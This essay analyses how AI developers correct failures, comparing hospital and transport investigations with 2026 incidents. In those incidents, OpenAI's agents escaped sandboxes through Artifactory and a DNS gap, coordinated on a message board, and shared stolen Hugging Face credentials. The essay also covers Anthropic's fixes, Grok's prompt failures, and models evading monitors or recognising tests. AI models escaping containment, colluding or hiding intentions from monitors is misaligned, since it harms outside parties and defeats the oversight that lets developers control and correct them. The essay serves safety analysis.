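Much of the evidence on corrective actions comes from hospitals, which investigate serious mistakes by a procedure called root cause analysis. In 2015 the US National Patient Safety Foundation published guidance called *RCA²*, in which the second "A" stands for "actions". It ranks actions mainly by how little they depend on people being careful, and asks for at least one strong or intermediate action from each investigation. The ranking adapts fairly well to AI:

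| Strength | Type of action | In a hospital | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Remove the hazard | Stop keeping concentrated potassium chloride on the wards | Train models on machines with no internet connection |
| Strong | Make the error physically or technically impossible | Use connectors that fit only the right gas supply | Keep backups where an agent's credentials cannot reach them |
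| Intermediate | Add checks, staff or redundancy | Use a checklist before surgery | Have a second model review risky commands before they run |
| Weak | Rely on memory and attention | Send a memo, hold a course, put up a warning | Remind staff to read alerts, or tell the agent to be careful |

Hospitals mostly choose measures from the bottom of this table. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) reviewed 302 analyses from eight years at a large academic hospital. Only 106 proposed solutions. Of the 731 solutions, 20% were training, 19.6% were process changes and 15.2% were reinforcement of existing policies. The same types of event kept happening despite repeated analyses.

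Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, found even weaker actions in Hong Kong's public hospitals. Of 760 recommendations from 214 investigations, they rated 82% weak, 15% medium and 2% strong. Training and education made up 61% of the total. In the Australian state of Victoria, Hibbert and colleagues (2018) rated 8% of 1,137 recommendations strong and 44% medium. The graders may have applied different standards, but strong actions were rare in both places.

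These studies graded the actions investigators proposed but did not measure whether patients were safer afterwards. *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, an article on safety in health care, points out that researchers have not rigorously studied whether root cause analysis works. Teams have reason to choose weak actions, because they can usually arrange a training course themselves, while a redesign needs money and the consent of other departments. An AI developer's investigators are in a similar position, since they can probably get a prompt changed in an afternoon, but not the architecture of a computing cluster.

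Instructions may change a model's behavior more than a memo changes a nurse's. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure during the ExploitGym evaluation. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products cut this rate more than a hundredfold. But about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven. A single agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest. Instructions are therefore worth having, and a company can measure their effect, but it should not rely on them alone.

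Transport investigators have a better record of getting their recommendations adopted. The NTSB has long reported that recipients adopt roughly four in five. This is impressive for a body that cannot compel anyone to act, but the figure does not measure how long adoption took or how many accidents it prevented. The board first called for automatic train-stopping technology after a collision in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. Congress required it in 2008, and the railways finished installing it on the required lines in December 2020. By the board's count, more than 300 people had died by then in accidents that the technology could have prevented.

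The remaining fifth can matter a great deal. In 2017 the NTSB asked six carmakers to limit their driver-assistance systems to the roads they were designed for, and to monitor drivers' attention better. Five replied, but Tesla had not done so 881 days later, when the board met to consider the fatal Autopilot crash in Mountain View. The lack of such limits and poor monitoring of the driver's attention had both played a part in that crash.

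### Three warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The company failed for a different reason each time, so each failure needs a different remedy.

The trouble began with broken training tasks. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not reach, and it tried unsuccessfully to make Artifactory fetch them. On 12 May, another agent with a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had it. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through Artifactory, and around that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. This information did not reach the people who led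 the response in July.

On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. On-call staff recognised the message board and the route into other systems, behaviour that led to the attack two weeks later. Apparently, no rule made such findings a reason to stop the evaluation.

On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that an intruder had created an administrator account and installed plugins that could run commands. They treated this as a break-in and did good security work, rebuilding the service, removing the shared credentials that agents had exploited, blocking the vulnerable route and reporting the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. But OpenAI acknowledges that the response leaders did not know about the message board, even though on-call staff had described it eight days earlier. The leaders concentrated on how the agents had got in, and hacking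 evaluations resumed on 7 July with the same models and the same impossible tasks.

The repair seemed to work at first. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that day. But an attempt at 00:06 on 8 July succeeded.

### OpenAI's plan of August 2026

OpenAI published its remedies on 26 August, in four groups: security, monitoring, training and incident response.

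The security measures were the strongest. OpenAI had already removed Artifactory from the environment where its research agents ran. It now promised to run risky model code inside virtual machines, with network controls around each machine and separate controls around the whole cluster, so an agent would have to get past both. High-risk work would have no direct or indirect internet access, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. OpenAI would also regularly have its own models attack these defences. These measures address the immediate cause of the accident, and an outsider could test them.

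OpenAI extended its automated checks of models' written reasoning and actions to training runs and evaluations. According to Fortune (2026), the monitors are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The duty to pause matters more than the alert, because people had already noticed the agents in May and June. The June evaluation continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. Under the new rule, staff would have had to pause it unless they could rule out a real problem.

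OpenAI says the new monitoring would have called in its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company had tuned its monitors using what it knew about this attack, so they may do worse with an unfamiliar one. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reflect its aims accurately. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

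The training changes address the deepest cause and are the hardest to judge. OpenAI promised to discourage unsafe behaviour across more of its training, to make agents more resistant to messages from unverified sources, and to set thresholds for intervening in a training run, but it did not publish the thresholds. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI could easily have removed such tasks or given agents a way to give up, but surprisingly, the plan in its technical report includes neither measure.

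The incident response measures were meant to address the failures of communication. OpenAI said it would define which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised communication between agents. It also said it would define who can pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. If the escalation rule had been in place in May, the team that saw the message board would have had to report it. Busy people overlook policies, so the rule becomes much stronger if software stops the work automatically when nobody responds. OpenAI said it was building that.

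The plan was clear about causes but had no named owners and almost no dates, and it described many measures as still under way. An internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board were reviewing the work. A company may have good reason not to name its engineers publicly, but without dates, outsiders could not tell which protections were supposed to be working by September.

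### The escape of 20 September

Twenty-five days after OpenAI published the plan, another research model got onto the internet during a search task in training. The system was supposed to send all the model's requests to a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the model found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot.

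Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown.

The August measures had therefore partly worked. Fifteen minutes was much shorter than the eight days that passed in July between the first break-in at Hugging Face and the alert that started OpenAI's inquiry, but the automatic shutdown did not help when the company needed it.

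Whether this repeated the July failure depends on how one describes that failure. The agent used a different gap, and the harm was far smaller. But both times OpenAI had given its models a filtered route to outside material and relied on the filter having no gaps, a design it had kept in the August plan. The company said that its safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

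OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

The more important change was to the design. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, describes an "offline world" for training and a large exercise in which the company's strongest models attacked the boundaries of that environment. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. Finding these weaknesses in its own test is much better for a developer than learning of them when another company reports a breach.

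OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now runs without an internet connection, that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. The company also monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

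Removing the connection should rank first, but OpenAI turned to it only after filters had failed twice. The 35-second figure is less informative than it sounds because it measures time only from the order to stop, which nobody gave in June. OpenAI should measure the time from a model's first forbidden action until the model stops.

By then the company had also arranged something closer to an outside check. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These assessors will be most useful if they can reopen a corrective action that OpenAI considers finished.

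### Anthropic's changes of August 2026

Anthropic had a simpler problem to fix, since its models had reached the internet through a connection that someone had left open. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused hacking evaluations of unreleased models, moved the riskiest internal evaluations to stronger isolation, and built a classifier to detect escape attempts. When the classifier detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

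This arrangement is better than OpenAI's August rule, which could leave a model running for an hour while people decided what to do. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on their message board only 26 minutes after first extracting secrets from its servers.

Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of rules. Testers should verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should confirm that every task is solvable, and monitor each run as it happens. Prompts should state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts ("You do not have internet access"), because a false statement of fact may lead a model to doubt that anything around it is real. These rules address the causes Anthropic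 found in its incidents, and they cover impossible tasks, which OpenAI's plan left out. Anthropic is relying on other organisations to keep their commitments unless it inspects the test environments.

Anthropic had started to repair its training before the summer. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks a model practises on) for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and required staff to fix each one before reusing it. Some faulty environments got through because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. OpenAI's on-call staff had made a similar mistake on 27 June. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, and it might also require a second person to agree.

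If a model loses reward during training whenever a monitor catches it cheating, it may learn to evade the monitor instead of learning not to cheat. Anthropic says it modified the classifier in its training environments to avoid encouraging such evasion.

In its spring programme, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it overlooked evaluations, especially those involving outside organisations. Its August measures addressed faults in the tasks themselves better than OpenAI's did. By November, OpenAI had probably done more to show that it could contain and stop a model.

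### Grok and the meaning of "fixed"

A company can keep the promises it made after one failure and still have another that looks much the same to outsiders. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects on the social network X. The next day, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every message. The company promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

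Less than eight weeks later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed a code update, which for 16 hours had fed the bot old instructions. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist. The company removed the code, published the new prompt and said it had restructured the system.

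The two failures had different announced causes. In May an employee had evaded the review process, while xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised. But in both cases new instructions reached a bot on a huge public platform before anyone had adequately tested how it would respond. The May remedy controlled who could change the prompt but did not ensure that an approved change was safe. If xAI had tested each change on a few thousand ordinary and provocative posts before releasing it, it would have had a good chance of catching both problems.

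The other two promises helped a little. Because xAI had published its prompts, outsiders could see in July that one told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and xAI deleted that line. Despite the monitoring team, a bad update stayed active for 16 hours.

Even the May failure was arguably a recurrence. In February 2025, an xAI co-founder had blamed an employee's unapproved edit for an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. When a company announces a fix, it should therefore define in writing what would count as the same failure happening again. Otherwise it can always find some difference between the two events afterwards. For xAI in May, a sensible definition would have been any change to Grok's instructions that made it post extremist material.

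### Testing a fix

When a fix is supposed to change a model's behaviour, the basic test is to run the model many times in the situation that caused the accident and count the failures. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, according to the rule of three. If one run fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700. If the team changes the fix after a failure, it has to start counting again.

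OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory passed three trials on 6 July, in which agents tried and failed to reach the internet. Even if those attempts had been a fair sample, three failed trials would be compatible with agents succeeding up to 63% of the time.

A team also needs to know how often the failure occurred before the fix. If the original rate was 1 in 2,000 runs, there is a 22% chance that 3,000 runs would show no failures even if the fix did nothing.

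A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be far too high, depending on how often the company will run the model. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and 20,000 agents with that failure rate would produce about 20 failures. To keep the chance of any failure below 5%, the rate would have to be below about 1 in 400,000, and it would take about 1.2 million runs without a failure to support that figure. Few companies will do this for every fix, so they also need containment that works when a model misbehaves.

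The runs have to be representative. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they could reason for longer, so a team that tested short runs to save money would get a falsely reassuring result. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. In July they were not, because one agent found a way out and told the others. Three thousand agents could all behave well when tested in separate environments but might still fail together if they could communicate.

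A model that recognises tests causes a more basic problem. Suppose it recognises 40% of its test runs and always behaves well in those. Only 1,800 of the 3,000 clean runs are then informative, so the team can claim only that the rate is below 1 in 600. Even this is optimistic, since the runs it recognises are probably those that most resemble a famous accident. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean runs can show how it behaves elsewhere.

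Tests that replay real work are harder for a model to recognise as tests. In a post on models that work for long periods, OpenAI describes replaying a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This test is worth repeating after every update, but it covers only known failures, so the company also has to monitor the model in ordinary use and count the failures it finds.

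Containment and shutdown are easier to test than a model's behaviour, because a firewall works the same way during a drill as during an attack. A team could trigger the emergency stop at random times on real training runs. Sixty successes in a row would support a failure rate below about 5% and would require far fewer resources than 3,000 long agent runs. If models are used to attack a sandbox as a test, they could still hold back, so people should try to break it as well.

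### How lessons reach other organisations

Anthropic found its first three incidents after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search transcripts that it already had but had not known to check. Its later re-creation of the Hugging Face attack also drew on details that OpenAI had published. OpenAI's decision to publish probably did more for safety elsewhere than most of its other corrective actions.

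Developers also need to learn from each other's accidents because their agents can affect one another. OpenAI reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. A developer that cleans up only its own systems after an accident may leave something elsewhere that another company's model could find.

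Engineers already have a good, widely known process for handling security flaws. They report the flaw, give it a public number and allow time for a repair. For example, OpenAI told JFrog about the first Artifactory vulnerability on 6 July, and later helped it reproduce the flaws and check its patches, so other companies that use the software can protect themselves. No comparable process exists for an unwelcome tendency in a model. A developer cannot send its competitors a patch, and each of them would have to look for the tendency in models that it trained differently.

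Without such a standard, a company can easily stay silent about an incident. The technology site TechRadar reports that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about an agent that had hijacked a German wiki forum, although the company called the incident similar to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI correctly said that neither it nor the wider AI community yet had a clear standard for reporting misalignment found in training, evaluation and deployment, but it did not need one to disclose an incident involving an outside website.

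Fear of lawsuits also discourages developers from sharing warnings, and California's case against OpenAI has probably added to that fear. Some details would help attackers, and explaining how training produced a habit may reveal commercial secrets. These concerns can justify leaving details out of a warning, but they rarely justify withholding it.

Competing US airlines have pooled sensitive flight data and safety reports since 2007 in a programme run by MITRE, a non-profit organisation, which removes identifying details before analysts look for common hazards. The airlines take part on the understanding that the regulator will not use the data to punish them. AI developers could set up a similar programme. Within a few days of an accident, before the investigation is complete, a developer could send the others a page describing what the model did and under what conditions, with search terms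 for finding the same behaviour in their own transcripts.
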